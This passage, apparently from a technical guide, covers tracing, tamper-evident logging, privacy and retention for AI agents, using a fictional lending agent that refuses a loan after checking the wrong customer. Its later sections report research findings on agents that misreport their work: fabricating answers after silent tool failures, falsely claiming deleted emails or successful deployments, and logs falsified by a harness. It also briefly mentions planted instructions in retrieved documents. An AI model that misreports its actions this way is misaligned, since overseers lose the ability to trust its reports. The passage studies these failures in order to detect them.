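The two model attributes are separate because a request for a general name, such as `gpt-4o`, may get an answer from a particular dated version. A lender that stores only the requested name won't notice when the vendor switches to a newer version. Neither attribute would reveal server bugs like the ones Anthropic had in 2025.

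These conventions are not final. In spring 2026 OpenTelemetry labelled them "Development", which means that names and structures can still change. They moved to their own repository in June, according to Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026). OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, the notice on the old page, now directs readers there. Wang checked the new repository on August 21 and found them still in Development, with no official release. Datadog's monthly summaries up to October don't mention stabilization either.

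A company can use the conventions anyway, but it should record which version its software follows. Version 1.37 replaced the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. Libraries that used the older conventions are supposed to keep using them until the user sets an option, so one trace can easily contain both names. A chart that filters on only the new name will omit spans that use the old one, without showing an error. Datadog reports that OpenTelemetry's Collector, a program that gathers telemetry and passes it on, has since May had a component that translates the names used by two rival conventions into the official ones.

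### Keeping one trace across several services

Suppose the lender's credit-report tool runs on an MCP server. The harness creates a trace of the run, and the server creates a trace of the request. The two traces are linked only if the harness passes its trace identifier to the server.

OpenTelemetry's MCP conventions, which appeared in version 1.39, define one span for the client and another for the server, with attributes for the method, the session and the tool. Greptime explains that if the harness already has an `execute_tool` span for the call, the MCP software should add its attributes to that span instead of creating a second one. Otherwise the lender would count each credit check twice.

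The request carries the identifiers. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) proposal documents the practice of putting them in a field called `_meta`, under keys that include `traceparent`. `traceparent` contains the trace's identifier, the calling span's identifier, and a flag for whether the caller is recording. The server gives its span the same trace identifier and names the caller's span as its parent. The C# software development kit for MCP already does this, but both sides have to support it, and an outside credit bureau might well ignore the field.

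### Run A-1042 as a tree of spans

Here is the fictional A-1042 run. The credit-report and policy tools are on MCP servers that pass identifiers correctly. The names omit the `gen_ai.` prefix, and lines marked with an asterisk appear only when content capture is on.

```
START       SECONDS  SPAN
10:42:01.0  14.3     invoke_agent loan-agent
                       agent.version=4.2  lender.application_id=A-1042
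10:42:01.1   2.0     ├─ chat example-model
                     │   response.model=example-model-2026-10-14
                     │   usage.input_tokens=14100
                     │ * input includes note: "A-1042: customer C-77"
10:42:03.1   0.2     ├─ execute_tool get_application
                     │ * arguments: A-1042    result: customer C-71
10:42:03.4   2.2     ├─ chat example-model
                     │   usage.input_tokens=14500
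                     │ * output: call get_credit_report for C-77
10:42:05.6   1.6     ├─ execute_tool get_credit_report
                     │ * arguments: C-77      result: default 8 months ago
10:42:05.7   1.4     │  └─ tools/call get_credit_report (MCP server)
10:42:07.3   2.1     ├─ chat example-model
                     │   usage.input_tokens=15900
10:42:09.4   0.4     ├─ execute_tool search_policy
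                     │ * arguments: "recent default"    result: refuse
10:42:09.5   0.2     │  └─ tools/call search_policy (MCP server)
10:42:09.9   2.8     ├─ chat example-model
                     │   usage.input_tokens=16300
10:42:12.7   0.3     ├─ execute_tool record_decision
                     │ * arguments: A-1042, refuse      result: saved
10:42:13.1   2.1     └─ chat example-model
                         usage.input_tokens=16400
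                       * output: refused because of a recent default
```

The two servers each add a span, for a total of 12. An investigator can see the wrong reference in the second model call's input and again in its output, as an argument.

The lender added `lender.application_id`, which is not an OpenTelemetry attribute, and it may be the most useful line in the tree. A search for its value would return both this run and the check for missing documents a week earlier, when the agent saved the note. Without it, the two runs would share nothing that a computer could easily search for.

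### Content capture settings

Content capture is off by default. In many libraries, a single setting, `OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_MESSAGE_CONTENT`, turns it on. A company that installs tracing without ever changing this setting will probably get the tree above without the starred lines.

This default makes sense because, as OpenTelemetry warns, the text sent to and from a model is likely to contain personal information. With a loan application, it almost certainly will.

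Greptime describes three options in the conventions: leave the content out, store it on the spans, or store it elsewhere and put only a link on the span. Storing it on the spans is convenient, but anyone who can open the trace can read the text, and many systems limit how much a span can hold. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for production systems with sensitive data or a lot of traffic. That suits the lender, whose engineers could then look at times and errors without seeing anybody's credit history. The main risk is that the link stops working because somebody moves the text or deletes it before the trace.

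Libraries may also have an option to shorten long text. This is dangerous when recording an agent because nobody knows beforehand which part of the input will matter. A limit of 10,000 characters per model call could cut the note about C-77 out of the record while the trace still looked complete. If the lender has to impose a limit, the record should mark where text was cut.

### How much storage this takes

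Suppose the lender handles 10,000 runs a day, each with 12 spans of 4 KB and five model calls with 60 KB of content:

- Spans: 12 × 4 KB = 48 KB per run
- Content: 5 × 60 KB = 300 KB per run
- Total: 348 KB × 10,000 runs = about 3.5 GB a day, or 640 GB in 183 days

Content accounts for 86% of this. The spans alone would take about 88 GB over the same six months. Either amount would fit on a good laptop's drive, although a commercial observability service may charge far more to store it than a disk would cost.

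Long runs take up far more space than short ones because the harness sends the whole history again with each model call. If the first call contains *b* KB and every later call adds *d* KB, then *n* calls contain

*nb* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2

If the full input to every model call is stored, a coding agent that starts with 50 KB and adds 5 KB at each of 100 calls would produce about 30 MB of stored input, of which only 545 KB is unique text. Storing each repeated block only once, as Yu and colleagues did, avoids this duplication.

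### How sampling loses the important run

Companies with a lot of traffic often keep only a sample of their traces. This works well for measuring average speed but badly for keeping evidence about individual decisions.

The simplest method, head sampling, selects which runs to keep as each one starts. At a rate of 1%, the lender would keep about 100 runs a day and have a 99% chance of discarding the record of A-1042. It could also miss a whole group of bad decisions. The chance that a sample at rate *p* contains none of *k* faulty runs is (1 − *p*)^*k*. If stale notes caused 50 wrong refusals, a 1% sample would miss all of them 61% of the time. It would take 299 wrong refusals to give the lender a 95% chance of keeping at least one.

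Better sampling rules don't help much at the start of a span. OpenTelemetry lists the attributes that software should supply at that point for a sampler to use: the operation, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port. These would all be the same whether the agent's decision was correct or wrong.

After a run ends, tail sampling applies rules such as keeping every trace that has an error or took unusually long. This is much better for finding crashes, but A-1042 had no errors and took only 14 seconds, so these rules would discard it as well.

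Tail sampling also has to hold traces in memory while it waits. Datadog notes that restarting the Collector wipes this memory, and that any change to the Collector's configuration currently causes a full restart. *OpenTelemetry Collector*, an essay on running the software, adds that the Collector starts to drop data when memory runs short under heavy load, so the most data is lost during the worst incidents.

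At 3.5 GB a day, the lender has no good reason to sample. A company that needs to sample could keep every run that changes the agent's memory or anything else outside the agent, and sample the rest. For the lender, that would mean keeping all runs that call `record_decision` or save a note.

### Signs that the capture is incomplete

Gaps in a trace are hard to notice because software usually doesn't report an error when it fails to record something. Similarly, an empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting (entry in OpenTelemetry's *Posts in 2026*, 2026). Most of these faults leave signs elsewhere, though.

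| Fault | Common cause | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Broken parent link | A service drops or ignores the trace identifier | The server's span starts a trace of its own, and the agent's tool span has nothing beneath it |
| Unrecorded subprocess | A tool starts a program that nobody set up for tracing | The operating system's records contain a process or file change that matches no tool span |
| Call that bypasses the gateway | A tool has its own access key and network route | The receiving system logged a request that the gateway didn't |
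| Missing model version | The software stores only the requested name | `gen_ai.response.model` is empty, or behaviour changes while the recorded name stays the same |
| Mixed conventions | Somebody updated one library but not another | A chart suddenly drops to zero while the agent keeps working |
| Lost telemetry | A Collector crashed or ran out of memory | The agent's traces stop, but the receiving system is as busy as ever |

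Several of these signs appear only when somebody compares two capture points, so the lender should compare them regularly. Each day, it could count the decisions in its loan database and compare the total with the number of successful `record_decision` spans. If the database has 10,000 decisions and the traces have 9,988, 12 customers got a decision that the lender may be unable to explain. Sampling would make this check much less useful, which is another reason not to sample.

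The lender can compare the contents as well as the counts. The credit bureau could supply a daily list of the customer references it received, and the lender could check that list against the applications it decided that day. C-77 would be on the bureau's list without an open application, and C-71 would have a decision but no credit check. The lender would then catch the error on the day of the refusal, even with content capture off.

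## Keeping records intact, private and available

Suppose an employee of the lender notices the wrong refusal before the customer complains. The employee opens the log and changes C-77 to C-71 in the second tool call, so the run now looks as if the agent checked the right person. An ordinary log file would show no sign of the change. With a tamper-evident log, the employee could still make the edit, but somebody who checked the log later could detect it.

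### How a hash chain exposes an edit

The usual method uses a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, the most common choice, produces 64 characters. The same text always produces the same value, changing one character produces a completely different value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same value.

A hash chain applies the function to each record together with the hash before it:

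*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *record*ᵢ)

H is the hash function, ‖ means "joined to", and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small working log of this kind, which starts from the word "GENESIS". Here are three records from run A-1042, with invented hashes of four characters:

| Record | Content | Calculation | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|---|
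| 1 | `get_application`: A-1042, result C-71 | H(GENESIS ‖ record 1) | 5b1e |
| 2 | `get_credit_report`: C-77 | H(5b1e ‖ record 2) | c940 |
| 3 | `record_decision`: A-1042, refuse | H(c940 ‖ record 3) | 27fa |

After the employee changes C-77 to C-71, a checker recalculates the hashes in order. Record 1 still gives 5b1e. Record 2 now gives e83d, but the log contains c940, so the check fails. If the employee replaces c940 with e83d, the check fails at record 3 instead, because H(e83d ‖ record 3) is 91b6, not 27fa. To hide the edit, the employee has to recalculate every hash from record 2 to the end of the log.

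That is easy, because the calculation needs no secret and anybody who can write to the log can run it. The chain protects against such a person only if somebody else holds a copy of a later hash. If the lender emailed 27fa to its auditor on the evening of the refusal, no altered version of the log will produce that value.

### What a chain misses

If the employee deletes record 3, records 1 and 2 still form a valid chain, and the refusal has disappeared. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents that design genetic material, points out that "every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain". A checker therefore needs the last hash and the number of entries from a source outside the log.

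A chain also can't reveal an event that nobody logged. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* gives the example of a signed, chained log that passes every check but contains three emails from an agent, while the mail gateway shows four. No check of the log alone could detect such an omission, because an agent that sends three permitted emails and a forbidden one, then leaves the forbidden one out of its log, produces the same log as if it had sent only the three.

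Records can be incomplete without any bad intent. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran several coding agents and kept a second record outside the harness. They found that SWE-agent, a research tool, had saved incomplete records in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. When the model sent several tool calls in one reply, or a call with an invalid argument, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection, leaving records that looked complete and orderly.

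One partial remedy is to refuse any action until its record is safely stored, as Shaw's approval service does. This closes the gap only for calls that go through the service.

Finally, a hash chain protects false entries as well as true ones. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the record kept by another coding agent, aider, and then made aider falsify that record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs. A chain would also protect the false explanation in run A-1042.

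Careful reading is a poor substitute for an outside check. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records and asked readers whether anybody had tampered with them:

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

The researchers revised their method of making the alterations until a strong model, shown both versions side by side, could no longer pick the altered one better than chance. An employee making alterations in a hurry would probably leave more clues.

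### Signatures, Merkle trees and write-once storage

A digital signature adds a secret to the calculation. The signer signs a record with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An intruder who can write to the log but doesn't have the key can no longer forge entries. Signatures are a weak defence, however, if the harness holds the key or if the lender itself wants to rewrite history.

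A Merkle tree makes it cheaper to prove that one record belongs to a log. Let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* be the hashes of the four tool-call records in run A-1042. The tree hashes them in pairs and then hashes the results:

root = H(H(*a* ‖ *b*) ‖ H(*c* ‖ *d*))

To prove that the credit-report call belongs to the tree, the lender gives the auditor the call's record and the hashes *a* and H(*c* ‖ *d*). The auditor calculates *b* from the record, works up to the root, and compares the result with a copy of the root obtained earlier. Such a proof needs about log₂ *N* extra hashes for a tree of *N* records. For a tree of the lender's 120,000 daily spans, each proof would need 17 hashes, or 544 bytes, and the auditor would see nothing about any other customer. With a simple chain, the auditor would also need every later record.

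Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these layers by attacking a log of 10,000 synthetic events at ten positions. Each column adds a layer to the one before:

| Attack | Plain log | Hash chain | Merkle tree | Root published outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap two records | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keep two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

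The chain missed attacks on the final event because each record in this design stores only the hash of the record before it, so no record stores the hash of the newest one. The Merkle scores hold only if the attacker doesn't change the stored tree. An intruder who controlled the whole machine could rebuild the tree, and only a copy kept elsewhere would reveal this, so that copy is the most important layer.

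Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their roots on a public blockchain. They estimate that publishing one root per 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. They recommend this for disputes between parties that haven't agreed on anyone to trust. The lender knows who its auditor is, so it could send the auditor a root every day instead. An insider could still rewrite anything logged since the last root, so a lender worried about this could send one every hour.

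Write-once storage prevents anyone from changing or deleting a file before a set date. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a hash chain on such storage is enough for internal audits. The main drawback of write-once storage is that the lender can't easily delete personal data from it, even when the law requires deletion.

### Records that somebody else writes

None of these methods helps with omissions and false entries, because the same party still writes the record. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving a call sign a receipt for it. In the lender's case, the credit bureau would sign a receipt containing the time, the result status, and hashes of the request and the response. It would encrypt the receipt so that only the lender could read it, then add it to a public log. The lender could later hash a request for C-71 and one for C-77 and see which matched the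 request hash in the receipt.

A receipt takes up 467 bytes. On a laptop, Figuera measured about 0.45 milliseconds to create one and 0.28 to check it, excluding network time. Size and speed are therefore no obstacle, but services have little reason to take part, and Figuera reports that none had adopted the system. Receipts also cover only calls made to participating services, and they are worthless if the service colludes with the agent's operator. The public log might also omit receipts, returning ten when it holds twenty, and all ten would pass every check. The lender could get much of the benefit now by asking the bureau to sign its daily list of customer references.

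The evidence is better for a ledger that a company keeps outside its own harness. Dai and colleagues used such a ledger to log all traffic between harness and model, every program the agent started, and every file it changed. They then compared it with the harness's own record. They counted anything that appeared only in the ledger as an omission from the record, and anything that appeared only in the record as invented or rewritten.

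In 84 runs whose rules were fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms. In an earlier set, using the exceptions named beforehand, it flagged 37 of 115 clean records, mostly because the last tool result in a run never goes back to the model. A company that adopts this method will probably need to spend some time tuning it.

The researchers also gave a model the rules and asked it to add fabrications that would escape detection. New text was always caught, but all 35 attempts to repeat a genuine sentence from the record escaped detection. A small fix stopped this in a second round but caused two false alarms in 21 clean records from one harness.

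In the hardest case, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before either the model or the record received it. The log of model traffic also contained the false pass. The operating system's record of how the test program ended revealed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed. A lender's closest equivalent to that record would be the credit bureau's own copy of the credit report.

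These were all coding tasks of at most seven minutes, but the approach should suit a lender's agent, which has only four tools. A gateway could serve as the ledger if the people who run the agent can't edit the gateway's log. But it would not have flagged A-1042, because both records would show C-77.

Few companies seem to have anything like this. Dai and colleagues used a model to review the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found none whose records an outsider could check without trusting the framework. A review with a second model gave the same result. In a June 2026 survey of how researchers trace agents, Wang and colleagues found no mention of tamper evidence, signatures or attestation (which lets an outsider verify what software produced a record) in the descriptions of the systems they compared. Some systems may have protections that their descriptions omit, but a buyer shouldn't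 assume so.

### The Agent Audit Trail draft

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for chained agent logs. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF's page for the first version lists it as an individual document with no intended status. Version 01, dated August 19, 2026, is not a standard either, so a vendor that advertises compliance with it is following one person's proposal. This version expires in February 2027 unless Sharif renews it.

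The draft requires each record to state whether the software wrote it before, during or after the action. If a control blocks an action, the record must come first, since a log written afterwards can't prove that the control was in place at the time. For high-risk systems, any action that changes an outside system needs one record before and another after. The draft also recommends that a separate component write and sign the records, so that the agent isn't reporting on itself.

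It forbids raw inputs and outputs in the audit log and stores their hashes instead. Short, predictable values can be recovered from such hashes, although Sharif states that nobody can reverse them. If the lender's customer references had eight digits, a laptop could hash all 100 million possibilities within minutes and find the match. A keyed hash prevents this because computing it also requires a secret.

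When a person has a right to have a record erased, under the draft a "tombstone" replaces it and keeps the original's identifier, time and hash. The hash still matches the one stored in the next record, so a checker can accept the gap. But a dishonest employee could use a tombstone to hide an embarrassing record, so the lender should require a second person to approve each tombstone.

The legal references also need checking. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* cites a July amendment that moved the start of the EU AI Act's logging duties to December 2027 at the earliest, but the draft gives August 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 is a forthcoming standard for AI system logging, but the draft describes it as a standard for AI life cycles. A company that wants a formal standard would do better to wait for ISO/IEC 24970.

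### Personal data and secrets in traces

According to Wang and colleagues, a trace may expose user data, confidential documents, credentials, tool arguments and results, and the agent's long-term memory. The trace of A-1042 might contain the applicant's income and address, the unrelated credit history of C-77, and the lender's key for accessing the credit bureau.

Keys and passwords are the easy case because they are almost never useful as evidence, and anyone who reads them can use them. The lender should remove them before writing the record and log only a label for the key that the agent used.

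Personal data is harder to handle because it is often the evidence. Deleting customer references would hide the mismatch in A-1042, and Xu and colleagues found that a standard filter can make faults harder to repair while leaving people identifiable. Pseudonyms work better. The lender could replace C-71 with P-418 and C-77 with P-902 throughout its logs, and keep the list that connects them in a separate system. An engineer would still see that the agent fetched the wrong person's report. Free text remains a risk, because an address or an employer's name can identify someone even after the customer reference is replaced.

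Another option is to encrypt the content and store it apart from the chain. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, the chain contains the tool's name, the time, similar details and a hash of the content. Each event has its own encryption key, so an auditor who needs three events out of a thousand gets only three keys. The auditor can confirm that the decrypted text matches the hashes, but can't read the content of the other events.

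This arrangement can also help the lender meet a duty to delete, because destroying a key makes the content unreadable while the permanent chain stays valid. However, Bindschaedler and colleagues derive every event key from a batch key, which they derive from one master secret. Deleting an event key therefore achieves nothing while the batch key or the master secret exists, because anyone holding either can regenerate the event key. A lender that expects deletion requests should instead generate an independent random key for each application. It should also add a random value to the content before hashing it and destroy that value along with the key, so that nobody can guess the content from the hash.

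Encryption only helps if the lender limits who can decrypt. A sensible division would be:

| Reader | Access | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Spans, metrics and pseudonymous references | Routine |
| Investigator | Full content of the runs in one case | An open case and a colleague's approval |
| Auditor | Full content of selected decisions, and proofs that they are in the log | Read-only, during the audit |
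| Agent and harness | Permission to add records | No permission to change or delete them |

The lender should log each time somebody opens the content, because the people who investigate agents can misuse customer data too.

### What data protection law requires

Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains two principles that limit detailed logging. Under data minimization, an organization may process only the personal data it needs for its stated purpose. Under storage limitation, it may keep the data in identifiable form only for as long as that purpose requires. The same article makes the organization responsible for demonstrating that it complies, which is hard to do without records. The lender therefore has reasons under the GDPR both to keep the trace of A-1042 and to delete it.

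For each kind of content, the lender should be able to state which question it is kept to answer and when that question will no longer arise. The chance that content might be useful one day is not a good enough purpose. The GDPR doesn't set a specific retention period. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, recommended in 2021 that organizations generally keep system logs for six months to a year, or longer where they can justify it.

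Technical protections don't exempt the data from the law. The GDPR treats pseudonymous data as personal if somebody can use additional information to connect it to a person. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, warned in its 2025 draft guidelines on blockchains that encrypted or hashed personal data can still be personal data. It advised against storing personal data on a blockchain where that conflicts with data protection principles. If the lender publishes anything, it should publish the root of a large tree rather than a hash for each customer. In describing their own method, Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open whether destroying a key counts as erasure under the GDPR.

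The right to erasure has exceptions, including for data that an organization needs to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim, so customer C-71 may not be able to make the lender delete the record of the refusal. Customer C-77 has a stronger case for deletion, because the lender never had a good reason to fetch their credit report. But that report is also the best evidence of why the agent refused C-71. As a reasonable compromise, the lender could keep the report encrypted until it has resolved the complaint, then delete it and keep only the finding that it belonged to somebody else.

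The lender also has to know that it holds the data. A search for C-77's own applications would not return A-1042, so the lender needs an index of every customer whose data appears in a trace.

### How long to keep records

| Rule or policy | What it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Logs of high-risk AI systems | At least six months |
| US Regulation B | Consumer credit applications and the information used to evaluate them | 25 months after the lender notifies the applicant |
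| US SEC Rule 17a-4 | Broker-dealers' business records | Six years for ledgers and trade records, three for many others, including business communications |
| US HIPAA Security Rule | Documentation that the rule requires of health organizations | Six years |
| Agent Audit Trail draft | Agent logs | 12 months for high-risk systems and six for others (suggestion only) |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, standard terms in 2025 | Most traffic through their developer interfaces | Up to 30 days |

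The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Ren and colleagues note that financial institutions keep these logs as part of the documentation that financial law already requires, so a bank may need to keep them for longer.

It's often unclear which parts of a trace these rules cover. Ren and colleagues find that neither the AI Act nor Rule 17a-4 makes clear whether a firm must keep prompts, retrieved text, memory changes and reasoning as records. The HIPAA rule has a similar gap. It requires health organizations to record activity in systems that hold patient data, but its six-year retention period applies to documentation and doesn't explicitly mention raw activity logs. Regulation B is clearer for a US lender, because it covers any recorded information used to evaluate an application. That plainly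 includes the credit report for C-77 and arguably the old note.

According to Ren and colleagues, Rule 17a-4 also requires a broker-dealer to store electronic records in write-once storage or keep an audit trail that can recreate a record after somebody changes or deletes it. A hash chain alone doesn't meet the audit-trail requirement, because it can show that a record changed but can't restore the original.

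The short retention periods at model vendors matter because a vendor's copy can independently confirm the lender's records. When Dai and colleagues retrieved OpenAI's stored copies of 708 model calls, every one matched their ledger exactly. If a customer complains two months after a refusal, the vendor may already have deleted its copy. Vendors also change their terms and make exceptions, for example for suspected abuse, so the lender should check its own contract. If it wants to use the vendor's copies as evidence, it should retrieve them soon after each run.

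The lender should keep the record of each note the agent writes for as long as it keeps any decision made with that note in the model's input. If it kept decisions for 25 months but routine document checks for only 30 days, the record of where C-77 came from might be deleted before an investigator looked for it. When a complaint arrives, the lender should also suspend deletion for every run connected to the application.

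Records can also become useless before their deletion date. In one constructed case in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a company loses an hour of authorization logs while moving to new storage, and an auditor can no longer tell whether one email had approval. If records are encrypted, losing the key has the same effect as deleting them. The lender should keep a second copy of its records and keys in a separate place. A few times a year, it should also pick an old decision at random and try to reconstruct it from the records.

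## Reading an agent's tool use from a trace

Somebody who reads the trace of run A-1042 from top to bottom will see four successful tool calls and could easily conclude that nothing went wrong. It is safer to ask the same five questions about every call. Here they are for the call that fetched the credit report:

| Question | Where to look | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools were available, and which did the agent choose? | Tool definitions in the model's input, and the model's output | It had four tools and chose the right one |
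| Where did each argument come from? | Everything the model received before the call | C-77 appears only in the old note, while the application contains C-71 |
| What did the tool return? | The full result as well as its status | Success, with a report for C-77 that shows a default eight months ago |
| What did the agent do with the result? | Later model outputs and tool calls | It looked up the rule on recent defaults and refused the application |
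| Did the outside system change as the agent reported? | The receiving system's own log | This call only read data, but the lender's database does contain the refusal that the agent reported |

Only the question about arguments exposes the error. To answer it, a reader can search for each argument's value in everything the model received earlier. The value may appear there exactly, appear in a different form (such as a date in another format), or not appear at all. A distinctive value like C-77 is easier to trace than a common one like "2", which may have many possible sources. The reader should also check whether the input contained another value that could have filled the same argument. In A-1042, that check turns up C-71 and makes the mismatch obvious.

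The list of available tools also shows what the agent couldn't do. None of the lender's four tools let the agent ask a person which reference was correct, although it could have stopped and raised the problem in its final message.

A reader often can't judge a single call without seeing the steps around it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, give the example of an agent that deletes a file. The user may have asked for the deletion, or a document that the agent retrieved may have contained a planted instruction, and the log entry for the deletion would look the same in either case. They recommend tracing backward from a suspicious step to its source, then forward to its consequences. For the lender, this means tracing the refusal back to the note, then finding any other run that received the note.

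### Patterns to look for

Some problems leave a recognizable signature in a trace, though most of the signatures can also have an innocent explanation:

| Pattern | Signature | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated calls | The same tool with the same arguments several times in a row | The agent is waiting for a slow job |
| Ignored error | A failed call, then a step that assumes it worked | The task didn't need the result |
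| Invented argument | A value that appears nowhere earlier and doesn't follow from anything that does | The model knows it from training, like a standard file location |
| Unneeded access | Data about a person or file that has nothing to do with the task | The agent had to open it to find that out |
| Untrusted text in an action | A recipient, amount or command that first appears in a web page, email or document | The user told the agent to take it from there |
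| Unsupported success | A final message that reports an action with no successful call behind it | The action went through a tool that nobody recorded |

Run A-1042 matches the signature for unneeded access, because the agent fetched the credit report of somebody whom the application doesn't mention.

Repeated calls are the easiest pattern to detect automatically. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) detects streaks of calls with the same tool and arguments and reminds the model that it is repeating itself, using a different reminder if the calls keep failing in the same way. Human readers should make this distinction too, because identical failures suggest that the agent is stuck, while changing results may only mean that it is waiting.

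The length of a run is a weaker clue. In *TensorBench* (2026), a coding benchmark, Gemini 3.1 made 66 tool calls in successful runs and 115 in failed ones, but Claude 4.7 made 69 in both.

Invented arguments are easy to find when they cause errors. *StateMirror* (2026) reports 9,595 confirmed hallucinated tool calls in 80,036 runs of the research tool SWE-agent, or about one for every eight runs. The search for these calls started from those that had failed or that the harness had rejected, so it would have missed invented values that happened to be valid. Those values are more dangerous for a lender, because an invented customer reference may belong to a real person.

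The influence of untrusted text is harder to trace. Wang and colleagues point out that an ordinary log can show that an agent opened a web page and later sent an email, but not whether the recipient's address came from the page. Summarizing a page may be safe, but sending an email to an address taken from it may be very unsafe.

### Why "ok" is not enough

Many monitoring systems search for calls with an error status. This finds broken tools, but it may be a poor way to find false answers.

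Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked a model questions that only a tool could answer, such as the balance of an invented bank account, and made the tool return something unusable. They counted a response as dishonest if the model stated a value that the tool hadn't properly supplied, or made up a reason for not answering. In the 172 cases where the tool reported an error, the model never did either. When the tool returned the status "ok" with unusable content, the rate depended on what was wrong with it:

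| Content returned with "ok" | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| Redacted value | 45.3% |
| Corrupted value | 23.3% |
| Stale or expired value | 18.6% |
| Missing field | 14.0% |
| Empty result | 8.1% |
| Text cut off before the value | 3.5% |

A search for error statuses would therefore have found only the cases where the model was honest. The main model was gemini-2.5-flash, which is small and old, so current models may do much better. But a reader still needs to see what the tool returned, which requires content capture.

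In the same test, Sethi and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt, instructing the model to label the retrieval OK or FAILED before answering. Dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.9% overall, and software can search the trace for the label. The label would not have helped with A-1042, because the tool returned a valid report, but about the wrong person.

### Claims of success

An agent's final message needs checking separately from its actions. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of risky agent behaviour, counts a faulty action and a false report of it as separate errors. For example, an agent with read-only access makes one error if it tries to edit a title, and a second if the edit fails and it tells the user that the title has changed.

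Sometimes the trace plainly contradicts what the agent told the user. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a Gmail clean-up task in which Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. A reader can catch this just by counting the successful deletions in the trace.

In other cases the trace agrees with the message and both are wrong. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes a test in which an agent, again Gemini 3.1 Pro, submitted a product return and received a forged success response. The agent declared the task finished without checking the order. Only the shop's own record of the order could have shown that the return had not gone through.

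In a third kind of false claim, the closest to A-1042, every step succeeds but on the wrong target. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports several examples from real programming sessions. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded to a different copy of the project from the one the user needed. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had tested the previous version.

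Yang and colleagues checked 435 work reports against the traces and found that 37.2% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. These claims ranged from a miscounted list to a fix that didn't work. The research group Transluce analyzed the same collection of sessions and found that agents oversold their success in 1.8% of them. The two figures measure different things, so a company that wants to measure false reports should first decide how serious a false claim has to be to count.

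User complaints also suggest that the problem is common. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users described, found that 10.3% of the reports involved an agent misrepresenting its own actions. Because this is a share of complaints, it is only weak evidence of how often agents do this overall.

### Provenance graphs

A trace lists events in order, but a later event doesn't necessarily depend on an earlier one. A provenance graph makes the connections explicit. In their June 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues build such a graph from two kinds of unit:

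- **Evidence units** have content that a reader can compare with other content. Examples are a document, a memory note, a tool's result, an argument or a claim.
- **Execution units** are things that happened, with an actor and a time. Examples are a tool call or a step of reasoning.

A single log entry often contains both a tool call and its result. For example, an entry for `get_credit_report` might include the report itself, which the graph would separate from the call and then link to it.

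The survey defines nine relations between units. The examples from A-1042 assume that the relevant tests confirm them:

| Relation | Meaning | Example | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | A step received an item | The second model call received the old note | Harness log |
| Generate | A step produced an item | The credit-report call produced the report for C-77 | Harness log |
| Update | A new version replaced an old one in the same place | C-71 replaced C-77 in the application | Version history, or comparison of versions |
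| Derive | One item's content came from another's | The argument C-77 came from the note | Comparison of the contents |
| Trigger | Something caused a step to happen at all | The default in the report prompted the policy search | Harness log if software started the step automatically, otherwise replay |
| Depend-on | A step would have gone differently without something | Without the note, the agent would have requested C-71 | Replay or a similar test |
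| Support | An item gives good reason to accept a claim or take a step | The "saved" result backs the claim that the agent recorded a refusal | Judgment of the contents |
| Contradict | Two items can't both be true | The application and the note name different customers | Judgment of the contents |
| Invalidate | Later, sufficiently authoritative evidence makes an item unusable | The corrected application makes the note unusable | Judgment of the contents, their dates and their authority |

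Replay here means running the step again with something removed or changed. Ordinary logging can't establish Depend-on, however detailed it is, because a log records only what happened with the note present. Wang and colleagues therefore advise companies that need audits to log each step and spend the rest of their budget on replay and human judgment instead of more detailed logs.

The distinction between influence and support matters most for the lender. The lender would test for influence by removing the credit report, rerunning the decision and checking whether the outcome changed. It would test for support by giving someone the report and asking whether it justifies the claim "this applicant has a recent default". The report for C-77 very probably influenced the refusal, but it doesn't support the claim, because it describes a different person.

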